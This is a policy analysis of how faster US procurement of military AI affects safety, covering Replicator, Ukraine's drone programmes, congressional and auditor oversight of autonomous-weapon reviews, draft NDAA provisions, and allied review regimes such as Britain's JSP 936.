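GAO thought other programmes could copy the use of proven technology and simple requirements, but not the nearly unlimited money or top-priority status. AI programmes often lack even the proven technology. Testers can also learn a lot about a steel hull from a few explosions and expect next year's hull to behave much the same, but this is not true of a recognition model.

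### What Replicator promised and delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in domains such as air and sea within 18 to 24 months, at a cost of about $1 billion over two years. An article republished by Air Force Times, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, put the plan at 2,500 to 3,000 systems, over half of them Switchblade 600s. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that some observers expected the programme to force decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy.

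The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defence official who said the department had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, quote an ex-official who said thousands more were on contract when he left in June 2025. They say the programme was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025, but that they can't say whether it met its goal.

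The Wall Street Journal relied largely on unnamed sources for its account of what went wrong. Of about a dozen systems, three were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials chose them. Some sources said the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested platforms and software before buying them. The military then changed the drone boats' software repeatedly, which added cost and delay. At an exercise in August 2025, software on several boats misidentified or missed objects.

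These reports suggest that skipping early tests didn't save time, since engineers had to deal with the same problems after the purchase. But budget problems also hurt Replicator, so poor testing can't explain the whole shortfall. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. People involved in the programme say it still took years off the usual buying process and that mishaps are a normal part of taking risks.

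Exercises exposed the failures before a war with China, and reportedly nobody was hurt, so Replicator is better evidence that hasty buying wastes money than that it kills people. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) may contain better evidence, since it covers whether the first systems could meet the needs of US forces in the Pacific, but it is classified and has no redacted version.

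### Which of Ukraine's conditions hold elsewhere

Ukraine is the best example of rapid change in military technology. According to CSIS, its forces field around 400 types of drone and use hundreds of thousands of drones a month. They coordinate the drones with software called Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas. Developers added applications one at a time as units asked for live video, secure messages and ways to tell friendly drones from hostile ones, and they could find out quickly whether a feature worked.

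Several conditions made this possible, and the United States shares only some of them.

| Condition in Ukraine | How far it holds for US forces |
|---|---|
| Crews fight a capable enemy every day and see what jamming does to their drones | Mostly only in exercises, and many suppliers can't get realistic test space |
| Losses are cheap: a sea drone costs about $250,000 and carries nobody | An autonomous US boat can cost a few million dollars, and a Switchblade about $100,000 |
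| People control most drones remotely and can often see when something goes wrong | The US Navy wants swarms that work without human command |
| Developers could build new software from scratch | US programmes must connect to decades of older equipment |
| An invaded country loses people for every month it waits | This holds in wartime, but much less in peacetime |

The figures for boats come from a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Remote control matters most for safety. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical drone strike, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. If the recognition software marks the wrong vehicle, the pilot may notice the mistake on the video. With an autonomous swarm, no one has the chance to catch it before the drones act.

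Combat also doesn't guarantee useful feedback. A drone pilot watches the target until the last second, but planners who send a missile at a distant building can't learn from a mistake until somebody checks the site. That can be slow, as the Minab inquiry showed.

There is some evidence that feedback from Ukraine improved particular products. AeroVironment says that years of work there helped it make the Switchblade much more resistant to electronic warfare. But CSIS gives no failure rates for Ukrainian drones or for Delta, and its analysis is mainly about military advantage. The evidence from Ukraine shows that fast cycles can produce weapons that work well enough to fight with, but not how often those weapons hit the wrong people.

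*The New Iron Triangle*, by the campaign group ARI, points out that representative data from war is very hard to find, which makes military AI more brittle. This supports the case for faster buying, because engineers need experience from real operations, but also the case against it, because the software is more likely to fail in those operations until they have that experience.

### When fielding early beats testing first

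Only some delays produce evidence about safety. A few weeks of blast trials showed which MRAP hull would survive a mine, which nobody had learned from the 21-month wait for the first contract. Waiting for Congress to pass a budget doesn't make a drone safer, and neither does waiting four months for a slot on a test range. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported that GAO blames testing problems for part of the delay in new weapons. Officials can cut these waits without reducing safety, but they do give up some safety if they cancel winter trials.

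Some errors are also easier to undo than others. If an update drains a drone's battery too quickly, the unit can go back to the old version by the evening. Nobody can reverse an attack on an ambulance or an allied aircraft. An order for hundreds of unsuitable boats falls in between, since the Navy can pay to modify them.

A simple comparison of expected losses shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a new AI system has a probability *p* of containing a serious fault. In the field, the fault kills *h* people a month until someone notices and corrects it after *m* months. Testing first takes *T* months and catches a share *d* of such faults. Every month without the system costs *b* lives that it would have saved. The expected deaths are then:

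- If the military fields the system now: *p × h × m*
- If it tests first: *b × T + p × (1 − d) × h × m*

Testing first is better when the test prevents more deaths than the wait causes, which is when *p × d × h × m* is greater than *b × T*.

The numbers below are invented. In every row, the chance of a fault is 50%, and the deaths of soldiers and civilians count equally. Unless the row gives a different figure, the test takes six months and catches 80% of faults, and each month of delay causes two deaths. A fault in the surveillance drone kills 0.5 people a month, and crews fix it within one month. A fault in the targeting software kills ten people a month, and nobody notices it for a year.

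| Case | Expected deaths if fielded now | Expected deaths if tested first |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone with an obvious fault | 0.25 | 12.05 |
| Targeting software with a hidden fault | 60 | 24 |
| The same software, but the test catches only 10% of faults | 60 | 66 |
| The same software, but checks after strikes expose the fault within a month | 5 | 13 |
| The same software in a harder war, where each month of delay costs ten lives | 60 | 72 |
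| The same harder war, but the test takes only one month | 60 | 22 |

Fielding the surveillance drone early is much better than testing it first. Testing the targeting software before fielding it saves 36 lives, unless the test is so poor that it finds almost nothing. In that case the six-month delay does more harm than good, which is a fair criticism of some formal tests.

Supporters of speed usually have the harder war in mind. Skipping the six-month test saves lives in that war, but shortening it to a month saves far more. A military that expects such a war should therefore fund test ranges, simulators and testers beforehand, so that it can get test results in weeks.

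Checking the results of strikes has an even larger effect, because it shortens the time that a fault goes on killing people. Good checks make early fielding the better choice even for targeting software, but without them a "field and correct" approach leads to little correction.

The comparison leaves out some things that favour caution. An average treats a 1% chance of a thousand deaths as equal to ten certain deaths, although the larger disaster might also widen a war. It also offsets the civilians a fast system kills by mistake against the soldiers it protects, although the civilians had no say in the decision. The comparison also leaves out something that favours speed, which is whatever engineers learn from early use that no test would have taught them.

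On this reasoning, faster buying probably does make military AI less safe where errors are deadly and hard to see, as in software that recommends distant targets. It may well save lives when the equipment's failures are obvious and do little harm. The Pentagon's current orders mostly don't make this distinction, which seems a bigger mistake than wanting to move quickly.

### The data that would decide it

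The real values of *p*, *h* and *m* are mostly unknown, at least publicly. New Pentagon scorecards call for faster contract awards and product deliveries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials could add a few figures on faults to these scorecards.

The most useful figure would be the rate of serious failures on each purchasing pathway, per thousand hours of use or per thousand recommendations. Analysts would have to compare similar products, because the urgent pathway gets riskier jobs than the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% share of faulty systems, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 435 systems on each pathway. That is more than all the uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026. Counting failures per hour would provide more evidence than counting faulty systems.

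Each programme could also record how many serious faults it found before and after fielding, and when someone first noticed each one. The critics' case would be considerably weaker if fast programmes found most of their faults in trials, and much stronger if troops or civilians found them. A low count after fielding would mean little unless the programme had looked for errors, so the record should also show how many strikes or recommendations somebody checked.

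Finally, the department could record every waiver of a test or review, with the reason for it, and track the systems that received waivers for two years. If they failed no more often than similar systems without waivers, the waived rule might be useless, and officials could drop it for everyone. If they failed three times as often, officials would know about the higher failure rate before signing another waiver.

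## Who can enforce the safeguards?

The Department of Defense wrote Directive 3000.09, interprets it, and can waive or rewrite it. If a service fielded a drone without the required senior review, its own staff would be the most likely to notice, and most of the evidence would be secret. The directive sets no penalty for skipping the review.

Pressure from outside can come from four places. Only Congress can both demand the evidence and stop the weapon, and it is usually slow.

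| Body | What it can examine | What it can demand | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Public and classified records that the department supplies | Testimony, documents and regular reports | Any programme, by passing a law or withholding money |
| GAO | Most of the department's records, including classified ones | Records, and a written response to its recommendations | Nothing, though a losing bidder's protest can pause a contract |
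| Pentagon inspector general | The department's records and suppliers' documents | Documents, by subpoena if necessary | Nothing |
| Courts | Evidence in cases that somebody has the right to bring | Evidence and legal arguments from both sides | An unlawful action, in that case |

### What the department must tell Congress

Congress has passed three reporting laws on the directive. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2024, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The third law covers waivers, and *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as the latest step in this series.

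That law is section 1061 of the 2026 act, which added section 130g to Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive". According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a database copy of the text, each notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, but the Secretary can put details in a classified annex. Section 1061 also added legal reviews to the yearly reports.

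Congress may not be notified of a waiver until up to 30 days after the decision. In a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, forces could use the weapon against many targets in that time. The department also has no duty to update Congress if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first gave. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to require such an update, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

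The larger gap is that a programme can avoid the senior review without a waiver. If an office decides that its drone is semi-autonomous or exempt, there is no waiver to report to Congress. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might also use its own authority to set aside one of the directive's testing duties. Lawyers could then argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive, so the department did not have to report it.

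Section 1061 does not require the department or the committees to publish the notices. Basumallik and colleagues mention no notice or yearly report in their July 2026 survey of these laws, and they advise readers to watch for disclosures about waivers. Outsiders cannot distinguish a year with no waivers from one in which the department granted ten and the committees did not publish the notices. Congress could easily fix this by requiring a public count of waivers each year, even when the count is zero.

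### Money, hearings and travel budgets

A reporting duty works only if failing to report has consequences. Congress gave Hegseth two months to explain his cuts to DOT&E in detail, and months later its members were still waiting. Senator Gallego wrote to request answers on the directive within two weeks, but a single senator's letter has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, though the majority party normally controls that decision. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, so members who have complained about the cuts will be able to call hearings and demand documents.

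Senators have also tried to make delay unpleasant for the officials responsible. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the Senate's bill contains many reporting requirements and would limit officials' travel until they meet set objectives. According to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a copy of the committee's text, one section would also limit funds until the department reports on and revises its use of the software pathway. These limits are crude, but restricting travel would give officials a personal reason to finish their reports.

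Congress's strongest tool is a ban on spending. It could use a defence appropriations act to bar spending on fielding an autonomous weapon without a senior review. An official who knowingly and wilfully broke that rule could face criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not approved, whereas ignoring a directive carries no such penalty. Such a ban would be politically hard to pass, because few members want to be blamed for keeping a weapon from troops, and a president can veto the bill.

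### Auditors who can look but not stop

GAO works for Congress, so the Secretary can't dismiss its head or cancel its audits. Much of what the public knows about DOT&E's lost staff comes from GAO. If an agency withholds records, GAO can sue for them, except for some records involving intelligence or internal advice. In practice this threat is weak. When GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case.

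GAO can't order anyone to follow its advice, and its 2023 recommendations on guidance for buying AI were still open in April 2026. Congress sometimes turns GAO's advice into law. The final defence bill from the U.S. House of Representatives has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations about technical data and contract incentives for the F-35 fighter.

Congress can also order GAO to review a specific subject and give it access to specific records. Under the same Senate text that Bill Sponsor carries, GAO would examine decisions about American forces in Europe, and the Secretary would have to hand over models, decision memoranda and dissenting views, including classified material. A similar clause for Directive 3000.09 would let auditors read the senior reviews and the written justifications for exemptions. Dissenting views might be the most useful, because they would show whether a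 tester had warned about a fault before the officials signed. Congress can also end GAO reviews, and another section of the bill would remove a requirement for GAO to review missile defence programmes.

The inspector general is closer to the programmes but less independent. The office sits inside the department, and its staff can investigate a complaint from a worried engineer or subpoena a supplier's documents. The office criticised the Army's augmented-reality headset. But the Secretary can stop an audit that involves sensitive matters such as operational plans or intelligence, if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. A president can also dismiss the inspector general, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others across the government. Even a completed investigation may stay secret, as did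 the evaluation of the first Replicator systems.

### Why the courts rarely help

Courts can enforce a safeguard only if someone has the right to sue over it, and hardly anyone can sue the Pentagon for skipping an internal review. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), students asked the courts to supervise the training and weapons of the Ohio National Guard after its troops shot students at Kent State University. The Supreme Court refused, holding that decisions about how to train and equip a military force belong to the elected branches.

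Soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service, under a rule the Supreme Court set in 1950. Foreign civilians face the obstacles that stopped the families of the *Vincennes* victims. Members of Congress usually can't sue the executive merely for ignoring a law they voted for.

Suppliers have better access to the courts, as the Anthropic litigation showed. That case made internal emails and official reasoning public, which few oversight hearings do. But suppliers sue to protect their business, so they have no reason to complain about a missing test that would have delayed their own product.

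The False Claims Act may be the most practical way to enforce the safeguards. An engineer who knows that a company faked its test results can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, which gives insiders a strong reason to speak up. But the Act covers false claims for payment, so it does not apply to a supplier that honestly sells a poor model under a contract with no performance threshold.

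Putting the directive into statute would help plaintiffs somewhat, because the department could no longer defend a skipped review by changing its own policy. A plaintiff would still have to show an injury of their own that a court accepts.

### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

The 2027 NDAA could change the legal position more than any of these bodies could. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212. In the Senate, a motion to begin work on the committee's bill got 50 of the 60 votes it needed on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

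On 8 December the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027, and the House Rules Committee planned to consider it the next day. The chambers still disagreed about how to pass it. According to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap bill to fund the government after 11 December. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law. The provisions below come from the summer drafts, and negotiators may have changed or dropped them.

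The Senate committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the Republican majority accepted it as part of its own draft. It is not hostile to the weapons, since it urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. According to the Arms Control Association, it would fill out the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" with features that a system must have:

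- Human operators can supervise it.
- They can intervene or stop it.
- It has fail-safes that allow manual control.
- Its controllers get adequate monitoring data.
- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- It operates in line with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

This improves on the phrase alone, because a tester can check whether a weapon has a stop command or keeps records. But a strict reading would rule out weapons that the directive allows. Nobody can call back Horowitz's air-to-air missile once its seeker is on, and a drone under heavy jamming can't send monitoring data. The committee took over substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026). Kelly's bill would have required such features only as far as practicable. That qualifier could allow the missile, but it could also allow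 many weapons whose makers found a stop command inconvenient.

The features also don't ensure that the operator has time to assess each target, so targeting software could meet every technical item on the list even if an officer approved each one in seconds.

The committee would put the directive's review process into statute and add criteria for testing. This would put the reviews beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that Kelly's amendment would "effectively override" the rewrite that President Trump ordered in June, by keeping humans involved in the "kill chain". That slightly overstates the amendment's effect, because the Secretary could still rewrite the directive as long as the new version met the statutory minimum, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never meant that a person approves each attack.

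Basumallik and colleagues point out that the draft does not directly address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. If it did not, a service with an urgent need in wartime would have to wait for both reviews or find a reason to call its weapon semi-autonomous. A short waiver with a fixed end date would be safer than relabelling the weapon, because Congress would at least know about it.

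Coons's bill might also cover more than weapons. The text from Coons's office (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have the Secretary sort autonomous weapons and "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" by how much human judgment they need to limit the risk to troops and civilians. Targeting software like Maven could count as a supporting capability, depending on the exemptions.

Finally, the committee would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban has long had support from both parties. It covers the decision but not the advice behind it, so AI could still help choose nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed forbidding that use in a separate bill. A president with ten minutes to respond to a software-generated warning would formally make the decision, but would have little time to check the warning.

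### A record of failures and near misses

The same Senate text would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, written by Rocco for the campaign group ARI, welcomed the repository, along with the draft's checks on AI models and its privacy assessments. Of all the proposals, the repository would do the most to show whether faster buying makes weapons less safe, because it would begin to supply the missing data. Near misses are especially important to record because they happen much more often than disasters, and a report that a drone locked on to an ambulance and then lost it may prevent the next drone from firing.

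The repository's value would depend on the reports it receives. A programme manager whose budget relies on a clean record has a reason to overlook incidents, and so does a crew that expects punishment. American civil aviation has dealt with this since the 1970s by sending confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and by giving pilots who report honest mistakes limited protection from penalties. The military could copy both features. It would also need to count hours of use and the number of strikes checked afterwards, because a raw total of incidents would make the most widely used and closely monitored system look like the most dangerous.

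The House proposed a similar AI incident and vulnerability programme. According to MeriTalk, it would identify, track, analyse and fix problems from the development, testing, purchase and use of AI across the department. It is broader than the Senate's version in some ways, because it would cover security weaknesses and problems that arise during a purchase. The two could be combined into one system, with the House's duty to fix problems added to the Senate's record of near misses.

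### How the House version differs

The House was less demanding on autonomous weapons. It would give the department a year to update its policy, compared with 90 days in Trump's memorandum, a deadline the department has already missed. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Knowing which commander was responsible would help investigators after a strike like the one on the Minab school, but it wouldn't improve the target list. The House's best contribution is its proposal to cover mission-planning software.

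Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, wanted to go further. Their separate bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify each AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI. This is a sensible check on software that misreads an image, but it would probably not have saved the school in Minab, because an officer who checked the target against the outdated record would have confirmed the mistake. The check would work better if the second source also had to be recent.

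### Statute or directive?

The best argument for putting the safeguards in statute is that an administration that wants weapons quickly can rewrite a directive without a public vote, just when the safeguards are needed. Statute also helps suppliers, who can design a weapon over five years without guessing which version of the rules will apply.

Supporters of directives reply that Congress legislates on technology slowly and sometimes badly. The 2026 NDAA, for example, orders the department to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, but counts only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year. That threshold would cover a widely used chatbot for drafting memos but not targeting software used by a cell of 60 planners. If the threshold were in a directive, Pentagon officials could correct it within weeks. Detailed laws also make officials write reports for Congress,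 which leaves them less time to read test results.

These objections apply mostly to technical details. Congress could write into law the requirements that shouldn't change with the technology: who must approve a weapon, that an independent party must test it, and that Congress must be told of every waiver and exemption. The department could keep error rates, test methods and definitions of new kinds of software in a directive and update them yearly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting any prescriptive rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them. That would guard against outdated rules, but the safeguards would lapse if Congress were busy or divided. An automatic extension until Congress votes on a replacement would avoid this.

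Both kinds of rule need people to apply them. The Senate committee would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that covered weapons work as expected in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt. But the administration wants to cut the operational testing account by two-thirds. Averaged over the 173 programmes on the 2025 oversight list, funding would fall from about $1.9 million to $650,000 per programme. If the new law added 50 autonomous weapons to the list, the average would fall to about $500,000.

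The effect of the new duty would depend on its wording. If a weapon can't be fielded until DOT&E approves the results, a small staff delays programmes for reasons unrelated to safety, and commanders demand waivers. If DOT&E has the duty but can't hold up fielding, it will probably rely on the services' own tests and approve results it has no time to examine. Congress could avoid both outcomes by setting a minimum budget or staff for the new work in the same year that it assigns the duty. The Arms Control Association noted the mismatch between the new duty and the proposed cut in July. The armed services committees can assign the duty, but the appropriations committees decide whether DOT&E has the money to carry it out.

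## How do other countries build safety into military AI purchases?

Congress and the Pentagon set the checks that American weapons must pass. Most other countries, unlike the United States, also have to check new weapons under a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires members to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Britain, Australia, Ukraine, China and every country in the European Union have joined the protocol. The United States and India have not, although American lawyers review new weapons under Pentagon policy.

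### One legal review for software that keeps changing

The duty to review a weapon applies when a country studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. An army that buys a drone abroad therefore has to review it even if the seller's government already has. The country's own officials carry out the review and don't have to publish it, and no international body checks their work.

Lawyers first check whether the weapon is banned outright, as biological weapons are. They also ask whether troops could use it lawfully, and for an AI weapon they need test results to answer that. Article 36 covers use "in some or all circumstances", so the lawyers could approve the drone with the vehicle recogniser but bar its use in snow, if someone had tested it there.

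It is hard to say when the duty applies to software that learns. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the protocol doesn't define "new". If a supplier retrains the recogniser every month, a country could treat every version as a new weapon, or only the first. The protocol doesn't define "weapon, means or method of warfare" either, so a country may decide that decision-support software needs no review.

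Lawyers would have too much work if they reviewed every version of the software, but a review of only the first version would soon be out of date. A country could decide in advance what triggers a new review, such as a new type of target or a drop in accuracy. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with cyber weapons, which also change over time, to look for suitable triggers. Goussac and Boulanin suggest using the contract to require the supplier to hand over the documents lawyers need and to provide for repeat assessments as the software changes. Buchan (2026), a professor of international law, argues that reviews can also help commanders learn how to use AI lawfully. The people who fly the drone would then know about the snow restriction.

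Even a thorough legal review leaves out many safety questions. A lawful weapon can still be unreliable, or hit the wrong building because of outdated coordinates, as apparently happened in Minab. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call the reviews essential but insufficient.

### Britain's risk ratings

Britain has added much more detailed rules of its own. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers AI from the first idea to disposal. Unlike the American directive, it expressly includes decision-support software, such as programs that propose plans or spot objects in surveillance images. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore have to comply. JSP 936 excludes search engines and common office tools whose output carries little risk.

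Officials give each use of AI one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
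| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which can delegate the decision |

Under this system, top officials see only the riskiest software, which avoids a difficulty with proposals to widen the American directive. Its weakness is that teams rate the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. For example, developers might rate a targeting program as moderate instead of severe on the grounds that an officer will check each target, and the service that wants the program could then approve it. If the officer turns out to have only eight seconds per target, the program will have been approved on too low a rating.

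Every service and agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organisation has a process for managing AI risks but doesn't test or certify anything. The organisation's board sends the ministry a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can check.

A project team has to define the conditions in which the AI will work, set performance targets for them and show that the AI meets those targets. It must also show that the AI behaves safely outside those conditions. For the recogniser, the team would have to decide whether snow is one of those conditions, and test the recogniser in snow either way. After an update, testers must check old functions as well as new ones. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

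JSP 936 sets no error rates, but it lets a team argue that AI is acceptable if it performs at least as well as the people or software it replaces. On the figures reported in 2024, Maven would have failed that test as a replacement for soldiers, because soldiers recognised tanks more often.

Suppliers must show that they are competent to deliver the product and justify their confidence in any third-party software they build on. Officials "should" consider contract terms on access to data, algorithms and models, but the ministry uses "should" to mean good practice rather than an obligation. A buyer can therefore follow JSP 936 and still lack the right to retrain the recogniser. A cover note acknowledges that many supporting tools were still in development, and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

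### How well Britain applies its rules

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), officials said their progress was at a "formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Army to a state-owned steelmaker, had named their responsible officers. All reported serious difficulty finding qualified people, and some wanted more consistent contract terms. The ministry says the level of governance matches the amount of AI in use, but outsiders can't check this because it gives no count of systems, ratings or refusals. The risk assessment toolkit isn't public either, according to a website made with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory.

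In CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), Di Cooke traces many of the remaining gaps to the contracts. The ministry's standard conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents rather than training data or model weights. JSP 936 requires monitoring after delivery, but contracts too often treat upkeep as an optional extra, so there may be no money for it. Cooke wants contracts to fund this work from the start and to name the events that trigger a decision on retraining. Cooke also proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and the model in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

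Cooke also proposes quicker approval for routine retraining than for a new purpose or design. Routine retraining would still need regression tests, since it can introduce new errors.

Since April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence has used a three-month fast-track process to buy software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. Much of that time probably did nothing for safety, but a three-month schedule may leave no chance to test a system in winter conditions. A pilot called the AI Model Arena, launched in November 2025, tests suppliers' models against the ministry's benchmarks. Cooke notes that the pilot is not permanent and that there is no defined process for using its results in later monitoring.

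Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas in which JSP 936 is hard to apply, including managing evidence and the interaction between people and AI, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow worked from the directive's text, while Cooke worked mostly from published policy. Neither assessment can show whether JSP 936 has stopped a bad system or improved one.

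### Australia, Ukraine, India and China

Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026. It requires military AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, the policy commits the department to an Article 36 review at acquisition. The article proposes a published rule on when to repeat the review for decision-support software, for example after retraining or replacing the underlying model.

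Ukraine lets military units buy their own equipment through an online market run by Brave1, a state body founded in 2023. The market offers more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones and AI-driven intelligence systems. Goussac and Boulanin write that a product reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market it. The review covers Ukrainian law, the law of war and NATO-compatible standards, but little is known about how it works, including how long it takes. In 2024 Ukraine's digital ministry said it did not intend to propose regulating AI in defence, because the country needed to innovate quickly.

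In October 2024, India introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in its armed forces. The framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

Most of the public evidence on China describes its ambitions for military AI. In 2017 President Xi Jinping called for faster "military intelligentisation", which means building AI and related technologies into the armed forces. A regulation on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022, but state media described it only in outline. Public sources do not show who approves a Chinese AI weapon, what error rate is acceptable or whether testers can block the weapon. China's checks may be strict or weak, so there is no public proof that it gains speed by testing less.

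| Country | When the check occurs | Who performs it | Does it cover decision support? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | From the start of a project, and again after major changes | Project teams, with more senior approval for higher risks | Yes | The rules and a general progress report |
| Australia | At acquisition | The defence department | Unsettled | The policy |
| Ukraine | Reportedly before Brave1 funds or markets a product | Not known | Apparently, since the market includes intelligence software | Very little |

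None of the three seems to publish anything like DOT&E's yearly assessments of named weapons. The United States remains more open about test results, even after DOT&E removed the links to its old reports.

### NATO, the European Union and common standards

In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. These include lawfulness, reliability and clear human responsibility, but they don't specify what a procurement officer should test. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in JSP 936 that a NATO board was developing a certification standard that might do so.

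The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as a drone's targeting software. A language model sold to both armies and civilians is still subject to the Act in the civilian market, and a military buyer could ask for the documents the Act requires the company to prepare. The European Parliament adopted non-binding guidelines on military AI in 2021. Member countries decide for themselves what to test before they buy.

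Goussac and Boulanin want governments to write their commitments on responsible AI into their procurement rules. Buyers would have to ask whether they need AI for the job, because enthusiasm for the technology can lead them to skip that question. They would also need an independent way to test suppliers' claims. Canada's defence department, which helped pay for their study, presented it with SIPRI in March 2026 at UN talks on autonomous weapons. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also has a section on responsible procurement.

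The SIPRI study's most practical proposal is for governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test protocols. Publishing error rates could help an enemy, who might attack in snow after learning that an image-recognition system often fails in it. A government could still publish its test method, such as what counts as a failure, how many trials a supplier must run and who keeps the test pictures secret. Britain's Defence AI Centre has taken a step in this direction with a handbook that, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, indicates how suppliers should design and document their AI.

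### Do a large buyer's requirements spread?

Countries might end up with similar standards without negotiating them if suppliers build for their largest customer and sell the same product to everyone else. A firm that has prepared training records and winter test results for the Pentagon could give them to Australia at little extra cost. But the firm might not volunteer them, and the Pentagon may have classified the test results.

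A smaller buyer can also insist on its own rules. Under Britain's JSP 936, the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. For exports, the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the customer will use the AI in line with that policy. JSP 936 therefore does more to protect British forces from other countries' low standards than to raise those standards. Britain may also struggle to get training data from an American supplier that earns far more from the Pentagon.

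Military AI products seem to spread between countries more easily than rules do. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. American treaties with Britain and Australia exempt certain equipment from normal export licensing, which speeds up transfers but doesn't ensure that test evidence comes with the equipment. The article in The Cove describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner country's model. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" In practice, according to the article, Australians use whichever standard the partner built into the tool.

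Allies that buy American software are affected by how well the United States tests it. If the Pentagon tests a targeting program less thoroughly, every ally that uses it faces a greater risk of an undiscovered fault. An ally's own rules reduce that risk only if the ally also has the staff, the data and the contractual right to test the program itself.
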